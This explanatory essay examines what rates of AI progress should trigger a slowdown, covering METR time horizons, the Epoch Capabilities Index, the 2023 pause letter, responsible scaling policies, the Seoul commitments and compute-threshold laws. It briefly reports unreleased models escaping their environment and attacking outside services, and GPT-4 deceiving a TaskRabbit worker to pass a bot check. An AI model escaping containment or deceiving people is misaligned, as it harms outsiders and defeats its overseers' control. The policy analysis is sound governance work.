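# What observable rates of AI progress should warrant slowing down

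## What counts as a trigger, and how the speed of AI progress is measured

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems have become much more capable since the early 2020s, and some of their developers now say the work may have to slow down. A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, develop the most capable systems, known as frontier models. People who would accept a slowdown would usually do so only if progress became too fast, a model could do something too dangerous, or something went badly wrong. These conditions are of little use unless someone can tell when they have been met.

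A trigger is an observation that someone names in advance and ties to a stated response, such as slowing development. Triggers fall into four kinds, based on what must be observed.

A rate trigger depends on how fast AI capability is growing. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, describes one in Anthropic's safety policy, which is met when progress is twice as fast as the fastest sustained pace from before AI contributed much to AI research. A level trigger depends on what a system can do, however quickly it got there. Cotra and Narayanan, in *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, discuss a hypothetical one, a controlled trial in which an AI succeeds in talking ordinary high-school students through making smallpox. A compute trigger depends on how much computation was used to train a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic steps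 of computer arithmetic. For example, a law might impose duties on anyone who trains a model with more than 10^25 FLOP. An event trigger depends on whether a particular kind of event has happened. Fist and Khan of the Institute for Progress, a US think tank, recount that in July 2026 unreleased OpenAI models broke out of the closed environment they were running in and attacked outside services. A company could promise in advance to stop training after any such escape.

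The response is a separate choice from the trigger. Two companies can set the same trigger, and one may respond by publishing a report while the other stops a training run. Slowing down is not always the right response. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist, responded to the smallpox example by saying he preferred tighter screening of the materials for making viruses, and he called a pause one of the least effective remedies. Pressed on what to do in the meantime, he allowed that some version of a pause could be warranted if the evidence was compelling and attackers could not simply turn to freely downloadable models of similar strength.

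### Why speed might matter apart from level

Carlsmith, a philosopher at Anthropic writing in a personal capacity, argues that making AI safe takes time. If developers don't have enough time at each stage to make sure the next generation is safe, they fail, and the failure could be fatal for everyone. Handing the safety research to AI systems helps, but those systems also need time.

Fist and Khan describe three risks of faster progress. Defences against engineered viruses may lag behind attacks, because protective equipment and safeguards take a long time to develop and distribute, and faster progress leaves less time to do so. A company's methods for monitoring its own models could fall behind the models. And since companies already use their best systems internally for weeks or months before releasing them, a faster pace would widen the gap between the systems a company has and those available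 to everyone else. A trigger based only on a model's level of capability doesn't account for these risks. The same model is more dangerous if it arrives three months after its predecessor than if it arrives three years after, because there has been less time to prepare.

Narayanan doubts that fast progress inside a laboratory leads to fast change outside it. Narayanan argues that organisations adopt technology slowly, systems have to learn from failures in real use, and people are reluctant to be test subjects, so the rest of the world will feel the effects gradually and see smaller versions of a problem before the large one. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, replies that harmful uses can occur before the most cautious adopters take up the technology. Cotra is particularly worried that companies will apply AI almost entirely to building better AI, so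 that everyone else feels the effects late and all at once. The July escape supports Cotra's point that harm can come before adoption, since the models were unreleased and outsiders were still harmed. It also supports Narayanan's expectation that smaller problems will come first, since it was a smaller version of the feared problem and served as a warning.

### Automation of AI research and recursive self-improvement

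Most rate triggers aim at one possible cause of fast progress, the automation of AI research, which means using AI systems to build better AI systems. Fist and Khan divide that work into software engineering, which is writing the code for experiments and training runs, and research taste, which is deciding which experiments are worth running. AI has advanced quickly at software engineering, but the evidence on research taste is less clear.

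Recursive self-improvement goes beyond automating research. It is a loop in which each generation of AI helps build the next, possibly at growing speed. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, distinguishes the two because research could become fully automatic without causing runaway progress. Davidson breaks the loop into three stages. More capable models supply more research labour, more labour adds to the total research effort, and more effort produces more capable models. The loop accelerates only if the gain carries through all three stages, and Davidson considers the second stage the most uncertain. Researchers need computing power to test their ideas, so extra labour adds little when chips are in short supply.

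Cotra estimates how much more research labour it would take to double the overall speed of AI progress while the supply of computing power grows as before. Capability comes from better methods multiplied by more computation, so if only the methods speed up, they must speed up by more than two, perhaps by two and a half to three; Cotra allows a range of two to three. Finding better methods takes both labour and experiments. In a simple economic model that weights the two equally, output rises with the square root of labour, so a speed-up of two to three needs four to nine times the labour. Faster research also uses up the easy discoveries sooner, which raises the requirement over time. Cotra's rough figure for a company that has kept up the doubled pace for several months is ten times the original labour. Each step rests on a disputable assumption, but the general conclusion is sound. A modest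 change in the overall rate of progress can conceal a very large change in how the research gets done.

### An illustration: response time and doubling time

A little arithmetic shows what "too fast" could mean. The following is an illustration, and nobody has adopted it as policy.

Suppose a measure of capability doubles every D months, and a safety cycle (testing a model, repairing its safeguards, adjusting the rules) takes T months. Over one cycle, the measure grows by a factor of 2^(T/D). If the cycle takes three months and the doubling time is seven months, the factor is about 1.35, so by the time the safeguards are ready, the newest models measure about a third higher than the ones tested. If the doubling time is a month and a half, the factor is 4.

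Let M be the largest tolerable growth per cycle. The condition 2^(T/D) ≤ M rearranges to D ≥ T / log2(M). The table gives the shortest tolerable doubling time, in months.

| Tolerated growth per cycle (M) | 3-month cycle | 6-month cycle | 12-month cycle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 5.1 | 10.3 | 20.5 |
| 2 times | 3 | 6 | 12 |
| 4 times | 1.5 | 3 | 6 |

The formula removes some of the arbitrariness, because anyone who proposes a maximum speed can work out which T and M it implies and defend those values. Under the formula, shortening T by staffing testing better can also bring development back under the maximum speed, just as slowing it would. But T is very different for testers and legislators, and a pace that a laboratory's safety team can follow may be far too fast for a parliament.

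The formula cannot supply M, which is how far safeguards may lag behind. Choosing M requires a judgement about how much risk to accept and for what benefit, and people who agree on every measurement can still disagree about that. The measure of progress is also not a direct measure of risk. Doubling a test score might double the danger, leave it unchanged, or carry a model past the point at which a certain attack first becomes possible.

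### METR's time horizon

One of the two yardsticks that recur in this debate is METR's time horizon, the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that a model completes with a given success rate. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* sets out the procedure. METR assembles self-contained tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, whose success a program can check. It pays professionals to do them and takes the geometric mean of the successful times as the length of each task; where it has no reliable times, it falls back on experts' estimates. A model then attempts every task several times, and METR fits a curve to the results. METR (2026) gives the equation:

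p = σ(β(log h − log t)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

Here p is the chance of success, t is the time the task takes a human, and β is how steeply that chance falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and p is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. The 80% horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/β), which is always shorter. For Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model from February 2026, the 50% horizon was about 12 hours and the 80% horizon was a little over one hour.

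The number measures how long tasks take people, though it is easily misread as how long a model can work unattended. Models usually finish the tasks much faster than people do. The people in the comparison are closer to new hires or freelancers than to employees who know the project.

METR measures the rate of progress by plotting models' horizons against their release dates and calculating how long the horizon takes to double. METR (2026) put the doubling time at 196 days for models released since 2019 and 131 days for those released since 2023. Its next large update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), came out on 20 November 2026. Citing the news site The Information, Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that the horizon now doubles every 3.6 months and that the best recent models, including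 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can do tasks that take people about one working week.

With a three-month cycle, the formula gives growth of 1.38 times per cycle for a doubling time of 196 days, 1.62 for 131 days, and 1.78 for 3.6 months. Someone who tolerates growth of up to 1.5 times per cycle would find progress slow enough using the 196-day figure, which covers the record since 2019, but too fast using the 131-day figure, which covers the record since 2023. Both figures come from the same project and differ only in their starting date. If a rate trigger doesn't specify the period over which to measure, the choice of period can therefore determine whether the trigger has been met.

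The horizons themselves are uncertain. METR's March 2026 analysis used only about 230 tasks, none longer than 30 hours, and the choice of tasks alone often makes a model's horizon uncertain by a factor of two in either direction. By May METR was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with that set. The human times are also noisy. Four-fifths of individual attempts fell within about three times the true length of the task, and four-fifths of the experts' estimates fell within four times. Better results on short tasks can even lower a model's measured horizon. When METR altered the data so that Opus 4.6 never failed a task shorter than 15 minutes, the model's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9 because the fitted curve became steeper.

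On METR's time horizon measure, a trigger based on the rate of progress is more reliable than one based on the level reached. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, carried the uncertainty about human times through the whole calculation and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, while a systematic error in those times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. An error that scales all the times by the same factor moves the whole trend line up or down without changing its slope. The slope could still be biased if METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people, and the available data can't show whether it did.

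A steady doubling time need not mean steady progress. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) re-estimated the difficulty of 228 tasks for 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of the time humans take. Difficulty hardly rose between 2 and 30 minutes, so going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains. Models with horizons in that range needed less improvement to double their horizons, so comparing today's pace with theirs would tend to understate any acceleration.

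Each METR evaluation also takes at least one to two weeks, and METR does not evaluate every important model. This delay is tolerable with a doubling time of several months, but would not be if the doubling time fell to a few weeks.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The other measure is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research group Epoch AI. It combines results from many benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions or tasks, into a single score meant to put models from different years on one scale. No benchmark can do that alone, because every model now passes tests that were hard in 2023. Epoch AI draws on more than three dozen benchmarks and requires at least four scores for each model.

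The method is the one used to compare school pupils who sit different exams. In Epoch's companion index of mathematics, the chance that model i answers question j correctly is σ(a_j(θ_i − b_j)), where θ_i is the model's ability, b_j is the question's difficulty, and a_j is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. Because many models answer some of the same questions, a computer can estimate all the abilities and difficulties together. By convention, Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) scores 130 and GPT-5 (August 2025) scores 150, and the other models are scored relative to these two.

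Epoch AI, using data from 1 September 2026, found that the best score had risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. For models without that ability, the slope was 6 points a year. The slope ratio, which is the recent slope divided by the earlier one, is about 2.3, and anything above 1 means acceleration. The rise since September 2024 looks linear. Later in September 2026, Alexander Barry and Jaeho Lee of Epoch AI reported a record score of 166 for GPT-6 Astra, almost exactly on the extended trend line fitted to models up to June. Progress is therefore more than twice as fast as in 2023 and 2024, but no faster than in 2025.

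Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested for a break in the trend by fitting eight kinds of curve to four measures. The curves ranged from a straight line to a hyperbola that reaches infinity at a finite date, and each was judged by how well it predicted results not used to fit it. The ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon and the mathematics index all showed acceleration. Two separate straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, did best overall, with the reasoning-model line two to three times as steep. Several other accelerating curves did nearly as well on individual measures, so Epoch could not settle on a precise growth rate. The fourth measure, based on a coding test that allows only five attempts and no outside tools, showed no acceleration, but it had only about a year of earlier data for comparison.

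All three measures that sped up depend heavily on programming and mathematics. Companies have trained their models intensively in both fields, where a program can check the answers, and Epoch warns that other skills may not have improved as much. A single score also hides differences between skills. GPT-6 Astra led the overall index in September, but Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 beat it on software engineering, 167 to 164. The scores are also too uncertain to reveal a change in speed quickly. Claude Fable 5 scored 162.5 in June, with a 90% interval from 159.3 to 165.8, a range equal to more than five months of progress at the current rate. Establishing a new speed therefore takes results from several models, which arrive some time after the change began.

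### Test scores and real work

Both measures rely on tasks that are easy to mark, and most research is not. METR's November update included work that calls for judgement. In one exercise, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared benchmark results with what OpenAI and Google have published about how AI performs on their own staff's work. At 80% success, the horizons inferred from ECI scores were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. A constant gap would not affect a trigger based on the rate of progress, but Naam also found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than the extrapolated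 charts implied.

A more basic objection is that measuring the speed of a change requires a scale with equal units, like degrees Celsius. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no measure of AI capability has them. The time horizon and the ECI give this some support, since they describe the same models over the same years, yet the first grows exponentially and the second linearly. If Lewis is right, as seems to be the case, "twice as fast" has meaning only on a chosen scale, which rules out any trigger based on the speed of AI progress in general. It does not rule out a trigger that names its scale, provided there is some reason to think that movement on the scale makes more work for the people who have to keep up.

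### Five tests for a trigger

The cases differ in their numbers and their authors, but the same five questions apply to each.

1. Does the line connect to a harm? Narayanan asks for something "tied to the real world rather than abstract notions of capability". The smallpox trial meets that standard directly. A doubling time meets it only through the argument about response time, and a FLOP count only if computation is a fair guide to what a model can do.

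2. Can anyone observe the crossing before the harm? Delay is one obstacle and secrecy another. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company let METR share its main conclusions but redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. An event trigger always comes too late for the event that sets it off, and is useful only if small incidents come before large ones.

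3. Did someone fix the line in advance? That includes the scale, the baseline and the period of measurement, each of which can reverse a verdict. Fist and Khan see a political advantage as well. Much of the quarrel over slowing down is a quarrel about forecasts, and a person who expects AI never to reach a certain line gives up little by agreeing on what should happen there.

4. Does a response follow, and does it act on the harm? A promise to "consider" measures is weaker than a promise to stop. A firm promise can miss too, as when one company pauses and its competitors carry on.

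5. What do false and missed alarms cost? A false alarm delays medicines and other benefits, and Narayanan adds that governments lose legitimacy when they restrict people's freedom over speculative risks. Carlsmith, who favours having the means to slow down, lists further dangers: international restraint can concentrate power, hand an advantage to authoritarian states, or let unused capability pile up and then arrive all at once. The cost of a missed alarm, on Carlsmith's account, could be human extinction. With errors so unequal and so uncertain, it makes sense to let cheap responses start on weak evidence and to demand more before expensive ones. Cotra and Narayanan disagree about how suddenly the dangers could come, yet both support one of the cheap ones, which is to let outsiders see how AI companies use their own systems.

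## The 2023 pause letter and the turn to conditional commitments

The Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), dated 22 March, was the first demand for a slowdown to attract worldwide attention. The institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from new technologies, called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems "more powerful than GPT-4" for at least six months. GPT-4, OpenAI's newest model, had been released eight days earlier. The institute wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include every important developer, and it wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the companies did not act quickly. During the pause, laboratories and independent experts would write shared safety rules, and outside auditors would check that developers followed them.

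Elon Musk and Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak were among more than 1,100 people who had signed the pause letter by 29 March (Kahn, 2023). The total eventually passed 31,000.

### A line drawn at the latest product

The signatories wanted the pause to start immediately, so they did not, strictly speaking, propose a trigger. They used GPT-4 only to define which training runs the pause would cover. The five tests still apply to that threshold.

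The letter's threshold, systems more powerful than GPT-4, was only loosely connected to harm. The signatories feared floods of propaganda, the loss of jobs and, eventually, the loss of control over civilisation, but they had no evidence about how far above GPT-4 any of these dangers began. A few days later, the Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) gave some examples of misuse. In 2022 researchers had shown that a model for designing medicines could also design biochemical weapons, and GPT-4 itself had tricked a worker on the odd-jobs site TaskRabbit into solving a puzzle meant to keep out bots. Neither system was more powerful than GPT-4, so the pause would have left both in use.

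Nobody could observe when a system crossed the letter's limit, either. The Future of Life Institute answered the complaint that nobody knew what "more powerful than GPT-4" meant by saying that the amount of computation in a training run was a good proxy for power, and that a pause could apply to runs above some threshold, but it gave no number. Outsiders could not have worked one out, because OpenAI had not disclosed how much computation GPT-4 took. Catelijne Muller, president of the AI organisation ALLAI, complained in the institute's *Policymaking in the Pause* (2023) that companies were building such systems behind closed doors.

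The threshold was also an accident of timing, because it was set at one company's latest product. If the letter had been written two months earlier, the threshold would presumably have been a weaker model.

The largest gap was that the signatories named no condition for resuming. They wrote that systems following the new rules should be safe "beyond a reasonable doubt", but they did not make the end of the pause depend on it. The six months also did not come from an estimate of the work to be done, which the institute conceded would "undoubtedly take longer". In the terms of the earlier illustration, the pause was shorter than the safety cycle it was meant to allow. The institute's 2025 statement on superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, was clearer about when a halt should end. Its signatories want to prohibit development until there is strong public support for it and broad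 scientific consensus that it will be safe, although they do not say how to measure either.

The Future of Life Institute argued that even if the alarm proved false, a six-month pause would be too short for other countries to catch up. No laboratory paused, so this claim was never tested. The institute's *FLI on a statement on AI risk and next steps* (2023) reported "no hint of a pause, or even a slowdown" two months after the letter.

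The letter had political effects. The Future of Life Institute's *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation* (2023) lists hearings in the US Congress, emergency meetings at the White House and a stricter draft of the European Union's AI law. But the psychologist Gary Marcus, a signatory, pointed out that no new law had passed. Anthony Aguirre, the institute's executive director, complained that companies admitted a pause might become necessary but were "unable or unwilling to say when or even how such a slowdown might occur". This was fair, though the letter had not specified when a slowdown would become necessary either.

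The 2023 pause letter came close to proposing a limit on speed. The signatories quoted an OpenAI statement that the most advanced developers might at some point agree "to limit the rate of growth of compute used for creating new models", and wrote that this point had arrived. But they then asked for a fixed ceiling instead.

### Whether the time had a use

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, now favours slowing down but still thinks a pause in 2023 "made little sense". In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) asks, "what would you do with the extra time?" The models of 2023 could not act coherently in the world or carry out significant deception or cyberattacks. Slowing down to study their alignment, meaning whether they pursue the aims their makers intend, felt to him like "trying to study the psychology of humans by performing experiments on bacteria". He thinks current models do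 show what can go wrong, so extra time is worth much more now.

Amodei ran one of the few companies that the pause would have stopped, and not everyone accepted the premise at the time. Holden Karnofsky (2023), then at the foundation Open Philanthropy, wrote in *We're Not Ready* that researchers could already learn a huge amount about alignment from the best models. He also thought it hard to rule out that a modestly larger model could cause a catastrophe. He added that some of the most important work, such as securing models against theft, could take years however capable the models were.

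Much of what the signatories wanted was institutional: new regulators, tracking of large computing facilities, audits, and liability for harm. None of that requires experiments on a stronger model. The computer scientist Peter Stone, quoted in the Future of Life Institute's policy paper, wanted people to get some experience of how existing systems "can be used and misused" before companies raced to build the next. Amodei's objection is therefore a good one against a pause for alignment research but weak against a pause to build institutions, although six months would have been very little time to build them.

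The signatories had another reason to act before anyone could measure the danger. They believed that nobody, including the developers, could "understand, predict, or reliably control" the systems. If developers cannot predict what the next model can do, they can measure its dangers only after training it. The institute cited the precedent of recombinant DNA, the joining of genetic material from different organisms. Biologists halted some experiments over potential hazards, agreed on rules at a 1975 conference at Asilomar in California, and then continued their work under those rules. The precedent shows that researchers can stop before any harm has occurred. It is weaker evidence that competing companies would stop, because those biologists worked mostly in universities and had no rival products to sell.

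### Pausing on a condition

By autumn 2023, many people who shared the signatories' worries were promoting a conditional pause instead. Under this design, a company continues development until a model reaches a specified dangerous capability, and stops there if the matching safeguards are not ready. Anthropic published the first such company policy in September 2023 and called it a responsible scaling policy. Karnofsky later popularised the term "if-then commitment" for the central promise of these policies, that if a model has a certain capability, then a certain safeguard must be in place. The capability that triggers the commitment is called the capability threshold.

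METR, then called ARC Evals, published a list of questions that a responsible scaling policy should answer, which Siméon Campos, posting as simeon_c (2023), reproduced in *Responsible Scaling Policies Are Risk Management Done Wrong*. The policy should explain which observations would show that it is, or might well be, unsafe to continue, which protections are needed to contain the risk at present, and how the developer will catch early warning signs promptly. It should also explain whether the developer is prepared to pause if it cannot improve its protections quickly, and how outsiders can verify that it keeps its word, or notice if it does not. One of ARC Evals' proposed limits concerned biological weapons. A model would reach it if its step-by-step help would let most people with any life-sciences degree develop such a weapon about as effectively as specialists with doctorates could without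 AI.

This design fixes two faults in the letter. The pause starts at a capability with an obvious connection to harm, and it has a stated end, when the safeguards are ready. The design also partly answers Amodei's question, because the pause comes later, when researchers have stronger models to study.

Karnofsky, who disclosed that he was married to Anthropic's president and through her had a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI, regarded the conditional pause as a compromise. He wrote that if everyone shared his view of the risks, the world would immediately stop AI development, as well as production of the chips most useful for large training runs and the search for better algorithms. Development would resume when developers could go somewhat further with negligible risk of catastrophe, and stop again before the risk rose above that level. This cycle might repeat for decades.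 He feared that a partial pause, such as a ban on large training runs alone, would let chips and algorithms keep improving, so that progress might be extraordinarily fast once the pause ended. He still thought some partial pauses could be worthwhile. A moratorium passed by the US Congress with broad public support would probably be good, in his view, even if enforcement was weak at first, but one that relied on executive orders would be bad because the next president might cancel them.

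His main argument for the compromise was that it could attract a broader coalition. Some people thought the dangers were far-fetched, others expected safety research to keep up, and others cared more about staying ahead of rival countries. None of them would support stopping now, but all could agree to stop under certain conditions, and they could argue about the conditions later.

The thresholds in these policies depend on how capable a model is, and hardly at all on how fast capabilities are growing. In principle the policies deal with fast progress indirectly, because a company has to stop if a model reaches a threshold before its safeguards are ready. That works only if the company tests often enough to notice and the thresholds cover the dangers that arise. In *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation* (2023), Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who had helped to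 refine the idea behind these policies, suggested that governments might directly limit how fast the effective training computation of frontier models grows, so that society could adapt more smoothly and would face fewer surprises. He did not propose a figure.

### The quarrel over risk levels

Campos accepted the principle of stating requirements that a company must meet before it continues, but objected that the new policies named capabilities without saying how much risk the company was willing to run. He noted that the US nuclear regulator requires reactor designs to keep the chance of core damage to 1 in 10,000 per year. Anthropic's policy called some outcomes "unlikely", which might mean one chance in ten or one in a thousand. If such an outcome occurred, nobody could tell whether the company had managed the risk badly or been unlucky. He also questioned why the limit for biological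 weapons referred to most people with a life-sciences degree, and whether a tenth of them would be acceptable. IAPS's *Responsible Scaling*, which compared Anthropic's policy with British government guidance, also called for verifiable risk thresholds.

Campos objected even more strongly to what he called the white knight clause. ARC Evals would let a developer continue with a dangerous system if it feared that less careful rivals would otherwise get ahead, provided it justified the decision to its board, its employees and the state. Campos argued that the clause "kills commitments" because every company thinks it is more responsible than its rivals. He acknowledged that Anthropic had adopted only a weakened form of it.

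Christiano conceded that the existing tests were "extremely rough and preliminary", that voluntary promises could not replace regulation, and that a private company running a 1% risk of causing human extinction could not fairly call itself responsible. He still thought that a very good policy, properly carried out, might reduce the risk tenfold, because clear signs of dangerous capability would probably appear before a catastrophe. Karnofsky also expected regulation to be necessary and stricter than anything companies would impose on themselves, and he saw the policies as a first attempt that others could improve. A commenter under Campos's post replied that everyone agreed the policies were insufficient, but believed that adopting them would make stronger rules easier to pass later, which mattered more. Campos had doubted that there was time, because he knew of no industry that had tightened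 a weak voluntary standard within five years, and aviation had tightened its standards only after decades of crashes.

Campos was right that a capability threshold does not show how much danger lies below it. But his remedy relied on probabilities that nobody in 2023 could estimate with any precision. Karnofsky put the chance of a world run by misaligned AI at anywhere from 10% to 90% if developers built very advanced systems soon. With a range that wide, a company could have declared almost any model acceptable. Testers can at least check whether a model has crossed a capability threshold, such as being able to help biology graduates make a weapon. More practically, Campos also proposed that an independent panel estimate narrower risks, such as the yearly chance that a given state steals a model, and publish its methods and results.

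### The Seoul commitments

The idea spread well beyond Anthropic in May 2024, when the British and South Korean governments announced at a summit in Seoul that sixteen companies had signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI, Cohere, IBM and Inflection AI, as well as Mistral AI of France, Naver and Samsung Electronics of South Korea, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute of the United Arab Emirates, and Zhipu.ai of China. Four more companies signed later.

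The signatories, which included most of the leading developers, promised to publish safety frameworks before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Each company would set thresholds at which severe risks, "unless adequately mitigated, would be deemed intolerable", explain how it had chosen them, and monitor how close its models came to them. In the extreme, each committed on paper to "not develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it could not keep the risks below the thresholds.

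But the companies set their own thresholds and assessed their own models, and none had to limit how fast its models improved. *New voluntary commitments AI Seoul Summit*, an early commentary that reproduces the full text, records that a threshold could rest on capabilities, estimates of risk, safeguards or the setting in which a model is used, so the signatories did not have to settle the argument between Campos and his opponents. The commentary also says the text should have covered companies' use of their own models to develop AI, and warns that people might not notice if a company published a framework that meant very little.

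Compliance was patchy from the start. In February 2025 the Midas Project (2025), a group that monitors AI companies, found that most of the original sixteen, including Meta, Mistral AI and xAI, had not fulfilled every part of the promise. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counted twelve companies with published policies that March, and METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies (December 2025 Update)* (2025) found the same number nine months later. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) reported that eight of the twenty signatories had defaulted, including all three Chinese signatories. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists six companies that had published no framework: 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and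 Samsung's framework covered AI that runs on its devices.

Publishing a framework is also easier than following one. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) found that outsiders often could not tell whether companies were following theirs, and that Anthropic and G42 had promised to commission outside reviews. In December 2025, Stelling, Murray and colleagues graded the twelve published frameworks in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, using 65 criteria drawn partly from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Campos, one of the co-authors, had urged this standard in 2023. They observed that new laws increasingly build reporting duties on the frameworks, much as Christiano had hoped. But they gave the frameworks low scores, and found the promises too vague for anyone to predict what a company would do when a model reached a threshold,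 or to check afterwards whether the company had kept them.

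## Limits set by training compute

A company can check whether a model crosses a capability threshold only after training it. Training compute, measured in FLOP, gives an earlier signal. Legislators in Europe and the United States have based their frontier AI laws on it, and several draft treaties would use it to ban large training runs.

### Estimating training compute

For a dense model, which uses all of its parameters on every piece of text, a rule of thumb gives the total:

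training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model, and tokens are the words or parts of words it learns from. Processing a token takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about four more per parameter. Meta trained its largest Llama 3.1 model, which has 405 billion parameters, on about 15.6 trillion tokens. Its estimated training compute is therefore 6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13), or about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP.

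Training compute can also be calculated from the hardware. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, calculate that one Nvidia A100 chip running at its top speed of 312 trillion operations per second completes about 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week. Ten thousand of these chips would need a little over five weeks to perform 10^25 operations, and longer in practice, because training never keeps them at full speed.

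Heim and Koessler, who study AI governance, explain why training compute suits regulators. It is easy to calculate, and companies do so before training because the runs are expensive. A cloud provider can confirm how much computing a customer used without seeing the model's design or data. A developer who cuts computation to stay under a limit usually gets a weaker model. Larger runs also cost more. Heim and Koessler put the chip rental for a 10^26 run at about $70 million at 2024 prices, so a limit set there exempts universities and small firms. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) adds that few companies make the chips, which helps governments trace or withhold them.

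There is still no standard way to count training compute. Heim and Koessler would include only pre-training, the first and largest stage, because later fine-tuning usually added about 1% and developers repeat it constantly. European and Californian legislators included the later stages.

### What the laws require

The table lists the main legal thresholds for training compute. Heim and Koessler describe the US executive order and the EU AI Act, and AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces the California statute.

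| Law | Line | What a developer above the line must do | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 (2023) | 10^26 operations | Tell the government about the training, the security of the model and the results of safety tests | Revoked in January 2025 |
| EU AI Act (2024) | 10^25 FLOP | Notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce systemic risks, secure the model and report serious incidents | In force |
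| California SB 53 (2025) | 10^26 operations, including fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | Publish a report on each new model and report critical safety incidents; larger companies must also publish and follow a safety framework | In force |
| New York RAISE Act | Computation combined with a cost test, in the 2025 bill | Duties on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports | Enacted |

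None of these laws requires a developer to slow down for crossing its compute threshold. President Trump revoked the American order in January 2025, before any model known to exceed its main threshold had been released. The following month, xAI released Grok 3, which Epoch AI estimated was trained with several times 10^26 operations.

In the EU, training a model with more than 10^25 operations creates a presumption that it poses systemic risk, which its provider may contest. Fenwick's *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute* points to a clause that also lets the Commission classify models below that threshold, using benchmarks and other technical evidence. *The EU can now inspect AI models* (The Next Web, August 2026) reports that since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate models itself, restrict their access to the market and fine providers up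 to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The operation count only brings a model to the Commission's attention. Keeping the model off the market could slow a company down, but the Commission would do that because of what it found out about the model.

California's law is milder, and the state's Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) called it a "very light-touch approach" based on transparency. Every developer above the threshold must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it threatens imminent death or serious injury. Developers with yearly revenue above $500 million must also send the state a quarterly summary of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of models, unless they specify another reasonable schedule.

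The law requires a large developer to write, publish, implement and comply with a safety framework. A developer that promises in its framework to pause at some capability threshold would therefore break the law if it reached the threshold and didn't pause. But it can rewrite the framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. The maximum penalty is $1 million, less than 2% of what Heim and Koessler estimate it costs to rent the chips for a single training run of 10^26 operations.

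The statute also defines incidents narrowly. Most categories require a death, an injury or harm from a risk of catastrophe, where a catastrophe kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. An escape that hurts nobody, like the one in July 2026, might count only if the model deceived its developer outside a test designed to provoke deception, and in a way that showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* that OpenAI, which had originally opposed the law, asked California to strengthen it after that escape.

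New York and Illinois have since passed similar laws. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes all three states' laws as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. New York's 2025 bill set both a compute threshold and a dollar threshold, according to MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047*. SB 1047, the stricter Californian bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, also used both. It covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million to train, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection.

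### Draft treaties with a ceiling

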